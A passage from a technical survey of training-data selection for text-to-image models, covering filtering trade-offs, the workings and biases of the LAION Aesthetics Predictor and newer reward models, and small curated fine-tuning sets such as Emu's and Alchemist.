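| Random 15M | 34.6 | 19.70 | 0.2220 | 0.2632 |
| 15M chosen by aesthetic score | 34.6 | 17.36 | 0.2299 | 0.2604 |
| 15M chosen by the rater and sampling rule | 34.6 | 16.20 | 0.2325 | 0.2645 |

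Training on the chosen half gave a better FID than training on the full set, in about half the time, but slightly worse scores on the two measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. FID was measured against MJHQ-30K, a set of images from the commercial generator Midjourney, which gives an advantage to a training set without dull pictures. The lowest-ranked images, which the method mostly drops, include crowded scenes with several objects. That may be why GenEval, which tests such scenes, did not improve.

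This is good evidence that training on half the images saves computation, but weaker evidence that the other half was useless. Both training runs were very short. With three passes each, the full-set model processed 90 million images and the half-set model processed 45 million. A GenEval score of about 0.27 is also low. The method beat random selection with larger models too, but the FID gain was only 0.43 when the team fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model.

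### Filtering that removed the text

A much longer comparison favored less filtering. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an open model for posters, infographics and other text-heavy images, describes two runs with the same small model. One used 1.18 billion deduplicated and recaptioned images from Re-LAION. The other used the 513 million that passed a further filter, which removed images that were very bright, very dark, strongly saturated, nearly uniform, oddly shaped or heavily watermarked, or had a low "natural score".

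After 1.6 million steps, the two models were level on DPG. The filtered one was somewhat worse on GenEval (0.624 against 0.648) and much worse on OneIG (0.348 against 0.436), which averages five scores. About 92% of the OneIG difference comes from one of these, text rendering, where the filtered model scored 0.118 against 0.524. The filter had probably removed many slides, posters and scanned pages, which tend to be bright and don't look like natural photographs.

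Repeating a small dataset too many times doesn't explain this result well. With 1,024 images per step, the filtered model made only about 3.2 passes over its data. It was already behind on a version of FID at the first checkpoint, after about 51 million images, before either model had completed one pass. The MOSS-Image team warns that this measure may be unfair when the training sets differ, and there was only one run for each set. But the collapse in text rendering is too large to attribute to chance.

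The team concluded that developers should describe flaws in captions instead of filtering out flawed images. For the final model, it removed duplicates and AI-generated images, which cut the dataset from about 5 billion images to 3 billion, and noted watermarks, blurred faces and compression damage in the captions. The model can then learn what a watermark is from images kept for their breadth, without learning that pictures normally have one.

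Li and colleagues had found no such harm from filtering, but they relied mostly on TIFA, which they say is mainly about large objects. They also noticed that the model trained on the billion unfiltered pictures often produced meme-like text, which they treated as a fault. Some of those pictures would have been useful for a model meant to draw posters.

Longer training can still call for a looser filter. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of CLIP models rather than image generators, argues that the best data is scarce and loses value quickly when repeated. If image generators tolerate repetition as well as Chickering and colleagues found, a strict filter may remain the better choice for longer than it does with CLIP models.

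### What openly licensed collections lack

Gokaslan and colleagues built a collection from Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. About 67 million allowed adaptation, and 26 million of these also allowed commercial use. Few had usable captions, so the team generated new ones with the BLIP-2 model. The most common original caption, the camera default "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", occurred 184,889 times.

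They trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on each set and asked people to compare the results with the original Stable Diffusion 2. People preferred the new model's picture 37% of the time when it was trained on 26 million images and 38% when it was trained on 67 million, so two and a half times as many photographs from the same source made almost no difference. A third model, trained on the larger set with a denoiser three times the size, showed no significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2. An openly licensed collection can therefore support a model of that quality, but because the denoiser was larger, this result doesn't show that the collection is as good as Stable Diffusion 2's training data.

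The CommonCanvas models were weaker at faces, general photography and paintings, and the smaller models were also weaker at named people. Their training photographs were about a decade old in 2023, so newer products, buildings and public figures are missing. A collection limited to the public domain may have wider gaps. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, the interviewer asks whether a model trained on such a collection could draw a modern city, neon lights or pop art. Jordan Meyer, one of the creators, says the first problem is image quality and calls CommonCanvas's photographs "washy", though Meyer was promoting a rival model.

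Synthetic captions can also leave out names. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. A generator trained on that pair learns something about cartoon dogs but not the word "Snoopy". Gokaslan and colleagues consider this useful for avoiding copyrighted characters, but the same loss affects landmarks, plant species and historical figures. Keeping some original captions reduces the loss. The MOSS-Image team used them 20% of the time where both original and synthetic captions were available.

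An open licence doesn't guarantee that famous characters are absent, either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by a CommonCanvas model trained only on Creative Commons photographs. The paper describes the training collection as free of copyrighted images of these characters, yet prints pictures of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from that collection. These may be photographs of costumes or merchandise. BLIP-2, which learned from LAION images, can also supply the characters' names, since it captioned other pictures with "elsa from frozen" and "pikachu".

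### Adding missing concepts

Selection can make a concept more common in the training set only if the pool contains examples of it, and a filter for general quality may remove the few that exist. *Mage-Flow*, for example, filtered out document-like images, among others, and later added synthetic pictures of text in many fonts and languages, along with extra pairs for rare concepts and unusual combinations. *Lens* likewise added private collections of posters and slides, and it rendered text onto random backgrounds.

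On a small scale, more examples can also replace careful selection. *AgentComp* (2025) reports fine-tuning tests with generated data for counting objects. Checking about 800 examples by hand and keeping the best 500 improved the results, but about 2,000 unchecked examples worked as well or better.

Some gaps in the training data can be filled after pre-training. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model trained on SAM photographs that had been filtered to remove artworks, with a text encoder that had not been trained on images. The researchers then taught the model art styles from a few examples. This suggests that styles can be added later, but it is weaker evidence that thousands of missing objects and people can be, because a style changes how a picture looks more than what it contains. The model had also seen some art during pre-training. Of 10,000 images checked after filtering, 72 still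 contained art, which would mean tens of thousands in a collection of about 10 million.

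## How an aesthetic score is computed and what it favours

Whether a web image gets into a selected subset often depends on one number, its aesthetic score. MONET, for example, uses a cut-off of 5.0. Developers also use these scores to grade the images their models produce. The best-known program for computing them is the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, which LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built in 2022.

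The idea slightly predates the predictor. In December 2021 a programmer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed CLIP embeddings for a large set of rated photographs and fitted a linear regression from the embeddings to the average ratings. The regression gave a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and pushing a generated picture along it made the picture look more "aesthetic". LAION used the same kind of model to sort existing pictures.

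### From a picture to a number

The calculation has three steps:

1. The program shrinks the image, crops it to a square and runs it through ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. The result is an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. It rescales the embedding to a length of 1.
3. It passes the embedding through five layers, which output 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 number. That last number is the score.

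The first step, cropping and rescaling the image, is standard in deep learning but loses some information. Hosu (2019) notes in *Effective Aesthetics Prediction With Multi Level Spatially Pooled Features* that the photographs in AVA, one of the predictor's rating sets, come in thousands of different resolutions. The people who rated them judged whole compositions.

In the third step, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds some constants. Most neural networks also have an activation function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the predictor has none. In *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the copy of the predictor in the research toolbox IQA-PyTorch, the ReLU lines are commented out, so they don't run. The code has only dropout between layers, which switches off random values during training and has no effect afterwards.

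Without activation functions, the five layers reduce to one. If $e$ is the embedding, and $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constants of layer $k$, the score $s$ is

$$s=W_5(W_4(W_3(W_2(W_1e+b_1)+b_2)+b_3)+b_4)+b_5=w\cdot e+b$$

Here $w=W_5W_4W_3W_2W_1$ is a list of 768 weights, and $b$ is the sum of the terms that do not involve the embedding $e$. The program multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight, adds up the products and adds $b$. The five layers store 927,969 numbers, but the score can be computed from just 769, the 768 weights and $b$. A copy of the original repository, camenduru's *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, has a linear version in a 3.71-megabyte file, the size of 927,969 numbers at four bytes each.

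A toy predictor with two layers and an embedding of two numbers shows how this works. Let the first layer compute $h_1=2e_1+e_2+1$ and $h_2=e_1-e_2$, and let the second compute $s=h_1+2h_2+2$. Substituting gives

$$s=(2e_1+e_2+1)+2(e_1-e_2)+2=4e_1-e_2+3$$

so $w=(4,-1)$ and $b=3$. Suppose that $e_1$ is high for mountain views and $e_2$ for product shots, although single numbers in a real embedding have no such tidy meaning. A mountain view at $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 5.6 and a product shot at $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 4.6, whether one goes through both layers or uses the short formula. With a ReLU after the first layer, the product shot's $h_2$ of −0.2 would become 0 and its score would rise to 5.0, while the mountain view would stay at 5.6. No single $w$ and $b$ could then describe every image.

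Because every embedding has length 1, the score depends only on the angle between the embedding and $w$. The predictor therefore measures how far a picture lies in one direction of CLIP's space. It cannot weigh one feature differently depending on another. If blur shifts the embeddings of a dreamy portrait and a scanned page by the same amount, it lowers both scores equally. Any subtler judgement has to come from CLIP. The formula also doesn't keep the score between 1 and 10.

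### Three sets of ratings

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between the score and people's average rating. The first version, LAION-Aesthetics V1, was trained on only 5,000 ratings according to Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, or 4,000 according to LAION's page for that version. V2, now in general use, was trained on three datasets. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, pieced together its history from repositories, papers and an unlisted video by Schuhmann that they found through LAION's Discord server.

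| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Photographs from contests on dpchallenge.com | Images generated by early models | Logos from LAION-5B |
| Number of images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of the total | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Raters | Users of the contest site | 294 volunteers | 18 volunteers |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
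| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Did the image makers agree? | No | Yes | No |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) is a research dataset from 2012. The contest site it drew on was in English, and the site's most active reviewers seem to come from a few rich countries. Buschek and Thorp looked at the top 50 reviewers, who had together written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

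Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from Discord communities interested in AI art, where users made pictures with JD-P's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* and rated them from 1 to 10. The 50 most active raters supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The documentation warns that the raters were mostly Western and that their taste will lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". The dataset is the only one of the three with a clear record of permission. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that every user agreed to release prompts, pictures and ratings into the public domain.

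Schuhmann added LAION-Logos so that the predictor could judge images containing text. In the published data, *aesthetic logo ratings*, volunteers rated how professional each image looks and how much they like it. A car workshop's banner, for example, got 6 for professionalism and 3 for preference from its only rater. Some entries are −1, presumably because the volunteer skipped the image, but the published averages count them as ratings. One emblem got preference ratings of 3 and 4 and two entries of −1, so its average is 1.25 instead of 3.5. If Schuhmann trained on these averages, some logos were among the worst-rated in the training data by mistake.

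Schuhmann lists 176,000 image-rating pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. This is consistent with the audit's count of 146,372 images, which have an average of 1.2 ratings each. For LAION-Logos, Schuhmann gives 15,000 images, but Taylor and colleagues found 26,730. The reason for this difference is unclear, though the collection may have grown after Schuhmann trained the predictor.

Schuhmann explained in the video that it worked best to include every dataset once. A dataset included once counts in proportion to its size, so AVA has ten times the weight of LAION-Logos, although Taylor and colleagues take Schuhmann to mean that the datasets had equal weight. One volunteer's rating of a generated picture typically counts as much as the average of about 200 people's ratings of a photograph. At most 312 volunteers determined 40% of the ratings that the predictor learned to reproduce. Their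 ratings are also much noisier than the photograph averages, because averaging 210 independent votes cuts the random error to about a fourteenth of a single vote's.

### Contest votes and plain likes

Users of dpchallenge.com voted on photographs in themed contests, such as one for skyscapes, so their scores reflect how each entry compared with others on the theme as well as how much they liked it. The volunteers for the other two datasets gave absolute ratings. Pooling the two kinds of rating treats a 6 from a contest as equivalent to a 6 from a Discord user.

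The AVA paper reports that contests on negative themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, which could bias the predictor against those themes. Suppose that entries in a contest about fear average 5.0 and those in a contest about skies average 5.8. A frightening photograph that got 5.6 did well in its contest, but it enters the training data with a lower rating than an average sky photograph. The regression's only inputs are CLIP embeddings, which represent themes well, so part of the gap between the contests ends up in $w$ as a general preference for skies. Subtracting each contest's average before training would remove that gap, but it would put the contest votes on a different scale from the other ratings. Training a second predictor this way would show how much the problem matters.

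Averaging also hides disagreement. A photograph that half the voters rate 2 and half rate 9 has the same average as one that everybody rates 5.5. The AVA paper reported that photographs with more disagreement tended to be unconventional. The dataset includes the full distribution of votes for each image, but the predictor learned only from the averages.

Schuhmann's last decision was to release the linear model because it ranked LAION's pictures in the most pleasing order "in our subjective view", although some networks with activation functions came slightly closer to the ratings. There is a case for checking the ranking by eye, since low error on contest photographs doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking of web images. But Schuhmann left no record that would let others repeat the check, and admitted in the video that some of the data-preparation code was lost. Taylor and colleagues go too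 far in concluding that the predictor follows the taste of one Western man, since Schuhmann chose among models that had all learned from other people's ratings.

### What each cut-off keeps

With V2, LAION scored all the pairs with English captions, 2.37 billion by Schuhmann's count, and published overlapping subsets.

| Minimum score | Pairs kept | Share of English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
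| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

A typical web image scores about 4.5. Raising the minimum from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that score at least 5, and about one in 3,800 of all the images scores at least 6.5. The first Stable Diffusion model was trained on the 5+ subset, while researchers often use the 6.5+ subset for fine-tuning, so "trained on LAION-Aesthetics" can refer to collections that differ in size almost a thousandfold.

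A score also means little unless you know which version of the predictor produced it. According to the counts on LAION's page for V1, about 15% of English pairs score above 6 on that version, compared with 0.5% on V2. On the V1 page, LAION also judged from samples that everything above 5 looked good, but that judgement concerned V1 scores, and 43% of English pairs scored above 5 on that version.

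### Captions and websites

Taylor and colleagues tested V2 on the LAION subsets and on two art collections, mostly with a cut-off of 6.5. For the LAION images, they checked whether certain words were more or less common in captions above the cut-off than in the 4.5+ set as a whole. They measured this by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a term $t$ and a score $s$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t)=\log\frac{P(t,\;s\ge 6.5)}{P(t)\,P(s\ge 6.5)}$$

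The top of the fraction is the probability that an image has the term in its caption and passes the cut-off. The bottom is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. Suppose 625 of 1.2 million captions belong to images that pass, the same proportion as in LAION's data. If 9,600 captions contain "lighthouse", 5 of them would be expected among the 625 by chance. If there are actually 20, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2 (with logarithms to base 2). A PMI of 0 means the term is as common among passing images as expected by chance, and a negative value means it is rarer.

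Of the identity terms Taylor and colleagues tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with scoring above the cut-off, and they appeared in the captions of 15,706 images that did. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared above the cut-off less often than chance would predict. Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less likely. Terms for Asian and African people were more strongly associated with passing than "Caucasian", "European" or "Latino". As a possible explanation, Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions seldom mention that a person is white.

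The result for women is based on thousands of images, but some of the other results are based on very few. Above the cut-off, "gay" appears in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. A few shop listings of one popular print could change the smaller numbers considerably.

Captions are also unreliable evidence of what a picture shows. "White" and "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, but "white" appears in 9,617 captions, many of which must describe flowers, walls or shirts. "Woman" could appear because the picture is a portrait photograph, a print of a famous painting or an advertisement for a dress. Testing whether the predictor gives pictures of women higher scores would require comparing portraits of women with similar portraits of men.

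The effect also depends on a very strict cut-off. The 5+ subset contains half of the 4.5+ images, so no term can be more than twice as common there as chance predicts. At 6.5, only one in 1,920 of the 4.5+ images remains, so much larger ratios are possible. A model trained on the 5+ subset may have had a much more even selection of images.

In the 4.5+ set, the 25 most common domains supply about 36% of the images and are mainly shops, stock agencies and web hosts. In the 6.5+ subset, the top 25 supply about 52%. Twelve of these aren't in the top 25 for the 4.5+ set, and they are mostly sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as Redbubble, DeviantArt, SmugMug and 500px. The domain doesn't prove who made a picture, since people also upload other people's work. Still, the images that developers value most seem to come disproportionately from individuals who make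 images for a living.

### The museum test

The second collection was 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, of which only 177 scored 6.5 or more. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a stained-glass work and a tempera painting. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of the 177. No work from the departments of African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian art scored that high. Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor scores art according to white, Western taste.

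The 177 images that pass make up 0.07% of the museum's collection, almost three times the share of LAION's English pairs that pass the same cut-off (0.026%). The differences between departments are more informative at a cut-off of 6, where the counts are larger.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) |
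| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.11%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |

These figures fit a simpler explanation, which is that departments full of flat pictures score higher than departments full of objects, wherever the objects come from. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. At the European sculpture department's rate, only two of the latter's 6,191 images would be expected to pass 6, so finding none is unsurprising. Greek and Roman art, which Western museums have long treated as the root of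 their tradition, has the lowest median of all 19 departments. A museum photograph of a vase on a grey background resembles a product shot, and the predictor probably scores it like one.

Taylor and colleagues mention this explanation but still call the result a bias towards Western art. Such a bias may well exist, given who rated the training images, but this comparison can't separate it from the difference between pictures and objects. A fair test would compare, for example, Persian and Indian paintings with European paintings of similar size and subject. Whether or not the scores have this bias, a strict cut-off leaves a model with hardly any masks, bronzes or ceramics to learn from, and some cultures are known mainly for such works.

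### The painting test

WikiArt, the third collection, avoids much of this problem because it is largely paintings. Its 81,444 images are mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Based on the shares Taylor and colleagues give, about 2.9% of the images pass the 6.5 cutoff, more than a hundred times the rate for LAION's English pairs.

| WikiArt genre | Images | Scoring 6.5 or more |
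|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 539 (11.7%) |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 693 (4.9%) |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 |

Two painters of French street scenes strongly affect the first row. Of Édouard Cortès's 214 images, 208 score above the cut-off, as do 168 of Antoine Blanchard's 170. If WikiArt files nearly all of these images under cityscapes, the remaining cityscapes pass at about 3.9%, roughly the same rate as landscapes. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures passes, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 do.

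There is convincing evidence that abstract art scores low. No abstract painting reaches 6, although about 25 would if abstract paintings reached that score as often as web images do. Cubism and Pop Art also score much lower than Realism, Romanticism and Impressionism.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism", but their numbers only partly support this, and "recognisable, pleasant views and people" describes the results better. Impressionist paintings have a median score of 5.89, close to the 5.87 for Realist ones. Hokusai's flat, outlined prints score very well, and the museum's photographs pass less often than its European paintings, though many old photographs are faded. The cause they propose is the large share of photographs in the training data, but this explanation is also incomplete. A regression trained mostly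 on photographs learns which photographs people liked. It will score photographs highly as a group only if people rated them higher than other kinds of picture.

They also argue that the predictor reproduces the male gaze, a term from film and art criticism for images of women made to please a heterosexual male viewer. Their evidence is the caption result and the role of LAION's male founder. The paintings don't support this reading well, since only three of 1,923 nudes pass 6.5 and the nudes' median of 5.45 is well below the portraits' 5.90. The argument may still be right about the web pictures, because an image can present a clothed woman for a man's pleasure, but word counts can't settle whether these pictures do.

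### Changing only the skin

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested how the predictor responds to skin tone. Using photographs of 210 real faces, Xu made the skin lighter or darker in three steps and left the rest of each picture unchanged.

The unaltered photographs scored near the top, and making the skin lighter or darker lowered the score by about 0.07 points on Xu's index, which is a small drop. Changing the background by the same amount lowered the score about as much, so the drop comes from altering the picture and has little to do with skin tone. Lighter skin still scored slightly higher, by about 0.03 points.

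The same test gave a different result on 54 generated faces. Darker skin clearly raised the score, and picking the highest-scoring of four pictures shifted the choice about one step darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Real faces showed no such shift. Lighting and shading in the generated faces probably changed along with the skin, so auditing a scorer with synthetic images alone could mislead.

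Xu regards the result as support for the photorealism claim, but the support is weak, because a predictor may give lower scores to badly edited photographs without preferring photographs to paintings. The experiment also neither confirms nor refutes the caption findings, since lightening a face doesn't change a person's apparent ethnicity, which involves hair and features too.

### Newer scorers

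Later scorers are larger and have better data, but most still give a single number. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) announced a predictor that hlky had retrained on a bigger CLIP model with the same three datasets. They called the ratings limited, at about 400,000 pairs in total, and planned to collect more from users of a free image-generation service. A later program, *aesthetics scorer*, was trained on such ratings, again made by people who generate images.

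PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are reward models, which developers use to steer a generator towards pictures people prefer. Unlike the LAION predictor, which scores the picture alone, they also take the prompt as input, so in principle they can give an ugly picture a high score when the user asked for one.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether reward models use that information. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for things people usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. They then generated pictures from both versions of each caption and scored both pictures against the rewritten version. HPSv3, a newer relative of HPSv2, often gave the conventional picture the higher score. When the prompt asked for a blurry, distorted tower, a clean picture scored 11.56 and one that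 followed the prompt scored 0.17.

Famous art also gets low scores. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images reach 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence against these models than the prompt experiment, because a scorer for generated images need not rate museum pieces highly, but it should measure how well an image follows its prompt.

The newer scorers are not clearly fairer either. Xu cites an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues in which ImageReward and HPS ranked white subjects highest. Some developers now use general multimodal models to rate images. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the ratings of 19 such models with those of different groups of people and found that 17 were closest to women's preferences when the prompt gave no information about the rater. When assessing images, nearly all best matched university-educated women aged 22 to 25, who are also a narrow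 group, though a different one from the Discord volunteers.

### Several tastes instead of one

Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, proposes collecting ratings from the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers. This would reduce the dependence on a few enthusiasts and could capture differences in taste. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) notes that research on taste has relied mainly on Western and English-speaking people. Its survey of ten countries found both shared preferences, such as one for symmetrical shapes, and cultural differences.

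More raters don't help much if their ratings go into one average. If one group rates three pictures 9, 3 and 6.5, and another rates them 3, 9 and 6.5, the averages are 6, 6 and 6.5. A cut-off of 6.5 then keeps only the third picture, which is neither group's favourite. With a separate score for each group, the same cut-off would keep all three. Guo and colleagues cite a similar complaint from the developers of the Krea model about reward models that average people's values.

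*Correct for Whom?*, by Goree, Khoo and Crandall, discusses predictors that adapt to one person's taste from a few examples. Such predictors suit someone generating pictures for personal use, but they are less useful for selecting a training set, which one developer chooses for everybody.

Taylor and colleagues want developers to replace general beauty scores with measures of properties they can name. AVA already has labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. A developer who wrote "we kept sharp, realistic views of landscapes and people" would tell users more than one who wrote "we kept images above 6.5". VisionReward, another recent scorer, partly does this by rating aspects such as lighting, colour and detail and adding the ratings with fixed weights. Guo and colleagues object that it overvalues brightness and cheerfulness, but they could inspect the weights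 and dispute them.

Computing several scores from the stored embeddings would take little computation, since scoring for each additional taste requires only another 769 numbers. Collecting enough ratings from each group and deciding which groups to include would be harder.

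## Fine-tuning on a small set of selected images

Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) did most of its training on images chosen by aesthetic score. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, lists the stages behind each of the four published versions of the weights. The fourth version, v1-4, went through these:

| Images used | Resolution | Steps | Images processed | Share of steps |
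|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's broad English set | 256 px | 237,000 | 485M | 20% |
| LAION's high-resolution selection (170M images) | 512 px | 194,000 | 397M | 17% |
| English images scoring above 5, at least 512 px, probably without a watermark | 512 px | 515,000 | 1,055M | 44% |
| LAION-Aesthetics 5+ | 512 px | 225,000 | 461M | 19% |

The fourth column is the number of steps times the batch size of 2,048. The broad English set holds 2.32 billion pairs, so the first stage covered at most about a fifth of them. The model then processed three times as many images from the aesthetic selections.

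Accounts differ on whether those later stages count as pre-training. Schuhmann wrote that the CompVis team used the 5+ subset "to train" the model. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* uses "fine-tuned" for a stage on the same kind of data, while the v1-1 card uses only "resumed". Pre-training is the better description because the aesthetic stages took 63% of the steps, and CompVis lists one batch size and one learning rate for all of training.

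The selected set was also large. LAION-Aesthetics 5+ has 600 million pairs, about six times as many as MONET. CompVis' extra rules on image size and watermarks reduced the set for the third stage, though the model card doesn't list how many images remained. MONET's similar rule on image size and aesthetics kept 3.2% of its web images. At that rate, the third stage would have had about 74 million images, and the model would have trained on each about 14 times.

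### Emu: from billions of images to 2,000

Meta's Emu used a second stage of a completely different size. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, describe a latent diffusion model with 2.8 billion weights in its denoiser, which they pre-trained on 1.1 billion images from an internal collection and then fine-tuned on 2,000. Meta did not release the weights. The team found the 2,000 images in four steps:

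1. Automatic filters for offensive content, aesthetic score, the amount of text in the picture and the match with the caption reduced a pool of billions to a few hundred million.
2. Filters for size and shape, a classifier that balanced subjects such as portraits, food and cars, and private signals such as the number of likes reduced these to 200,000.
3. Generalist annotators cut the 200,000 to 20,000. Their job was to throw out the poor and middling pictures without losing good ones.
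4. Annotators who knew the principles of photography kept the best 2,000.

People therefore judged only the last 200,000 images. An unusual picture with a low aesthetic score never reached anyone who might have liked it.

The specialists worked from written criteria. They looked for composition that follows professional rules such as the rule of thirds, angled light, vivid colours with strong contrast, and a sharp subject against an uncluttered but not dull background. They rejected pictures in which one colour dominates, which must have excluded most black-and-white photography. They also answered subjective questions, including whether a picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a choice is "subjective and culturally dependent". But their criteria are at least specific properties that people can dispute, which is what Taylor and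 colleagues want instead of a general beauty score.

The team then wrote a caption for each image by hand. Some of the images were smaller than the 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that Emu produces, so the team enlarged them with a second diffusion model, which generated part of their fine detail.

Fine-tuning used batches of 64 images for at most 15,000 steps. The formula for the average number of passes gives

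$$E=\frac{S\,B}{N}=\frac{15{,}000\times 64}{2{,}000}=480$$

so the model may have trained on each image up to 480 times. The whole stage processed at most 960,000 images, fewer than one for every thousand in the pre-training set. Dai and colleagues set the limit by trial. The training error was still falling when they stopped, but longer runs overfitted and made the model worse at depicting a wide range of things. Repetition on this scale also raises the risk of memorisation.

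### What people preferred, and why

Dai and colleagues compared Emu with its pre-trained version on 1,600 PartiPrompts, a standard test set, and 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for. Five annotators judged which of two pictures looked better without seeing the prompt, and three others judged which picture fitted the prompt better.

| | Looks: Emu preferred | Looks: pre-trained preferred | Fit to prompt: Emu preferred | Fit to prompt: pre-trained preferred |
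|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 15.4% | 36.7% | 21.0% |
| User prompts | 91.2% | 7.9% | 47.9% | 18.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Fine-tuning made the images look much better and also improved how well they fit the prompt. Dai and colleagues suspect that the hand-written captions improved the fit, since the pre-training captions were much noisier.

Along with the images and captions, the noise offset changed between the two stages, from 0.02 in the last part of pre-training to 0.1 in fine-tuning. This setting shifts the overall level of the added noise, which helps a model produce strong contrast, and Dai and colleagues count contrast as part of a picture's appeal. The 82.9% therefore measures the effect of the whole second stage, and some of it may not be due to the careful selection of images. Fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary images, with hand-written captions and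 the same offset, would have shown how much.

A test of dataset size gives better evidence about the images themselves. The team fine-tuned on random subsets of the 2,000 images and compared each resulting model with SDXL, a 2023 model from Stability AI.

| Fine-tuning images | Preferred to SDXL | Tie | SDXL preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 1.4% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 1.5% | 38.2% |
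| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.9% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 2.6% | 30.4% |

The first 100 images raised the win rate by 35.5 points, and the next 1,900 added 6.7. If the test used all 1,600 PartiPrompts, the sampling error on each win rate is a little over one point. In that case, it is uncertain whether going from 100 to 1,000 images improved the win rate, but going from 100 to 2,000 probably did.

Developers at the image-generation service Playground built a similar system using ratings from users rather than specialists. According to *Playground v2.5* (2024), the system assembled candidate datasets from several sources, and the team trained on them in rounds, comparing grids of pictures to decide which set to keep. They aimed to improve faces, eyes, hair and lighting, a narrower goal than Emu's. Users preferred the finished model's pictures to SDXL's 4.8 times as often as the reverse, but the team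 had also trained the model from scratch with a new noise schedule, so the figure is weak evidence of the selected images' effect.

### Alchemist: a score read from a model's attention

Yandex's Alchemist is a public dataset of this kind. To build it, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) started from about 10 billion web images and ignored the captions, reasoning that a good image with a bad caption can be recaptioned.

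They first removed unsafe images and those with an area below 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Simple classifiers then removed images with watermarks, compression damage, motion blur or little aesthetic appeal, which left about a billion. They next removed duplicates and images that scored below a cut-off on TOPIQ, a model that rates technical quality, which left 300 million. They set the cut-off partly to keep the set from filling up with architecture and interiors.

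To choose among the 300 million, the team took a score from inside a text-to-image model. Its denoiser contains cross-attention layers, which relate each part of the picture to each word of the prompt. For every word, such a layer produces a map that has high values where the word matters most. The scoring works as follows:

1. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and gives it to the denoiser with a fixed prompt of 23 keywords, such as "complex", "aesthetic", "cinematic", "blurry" and "midjourney".
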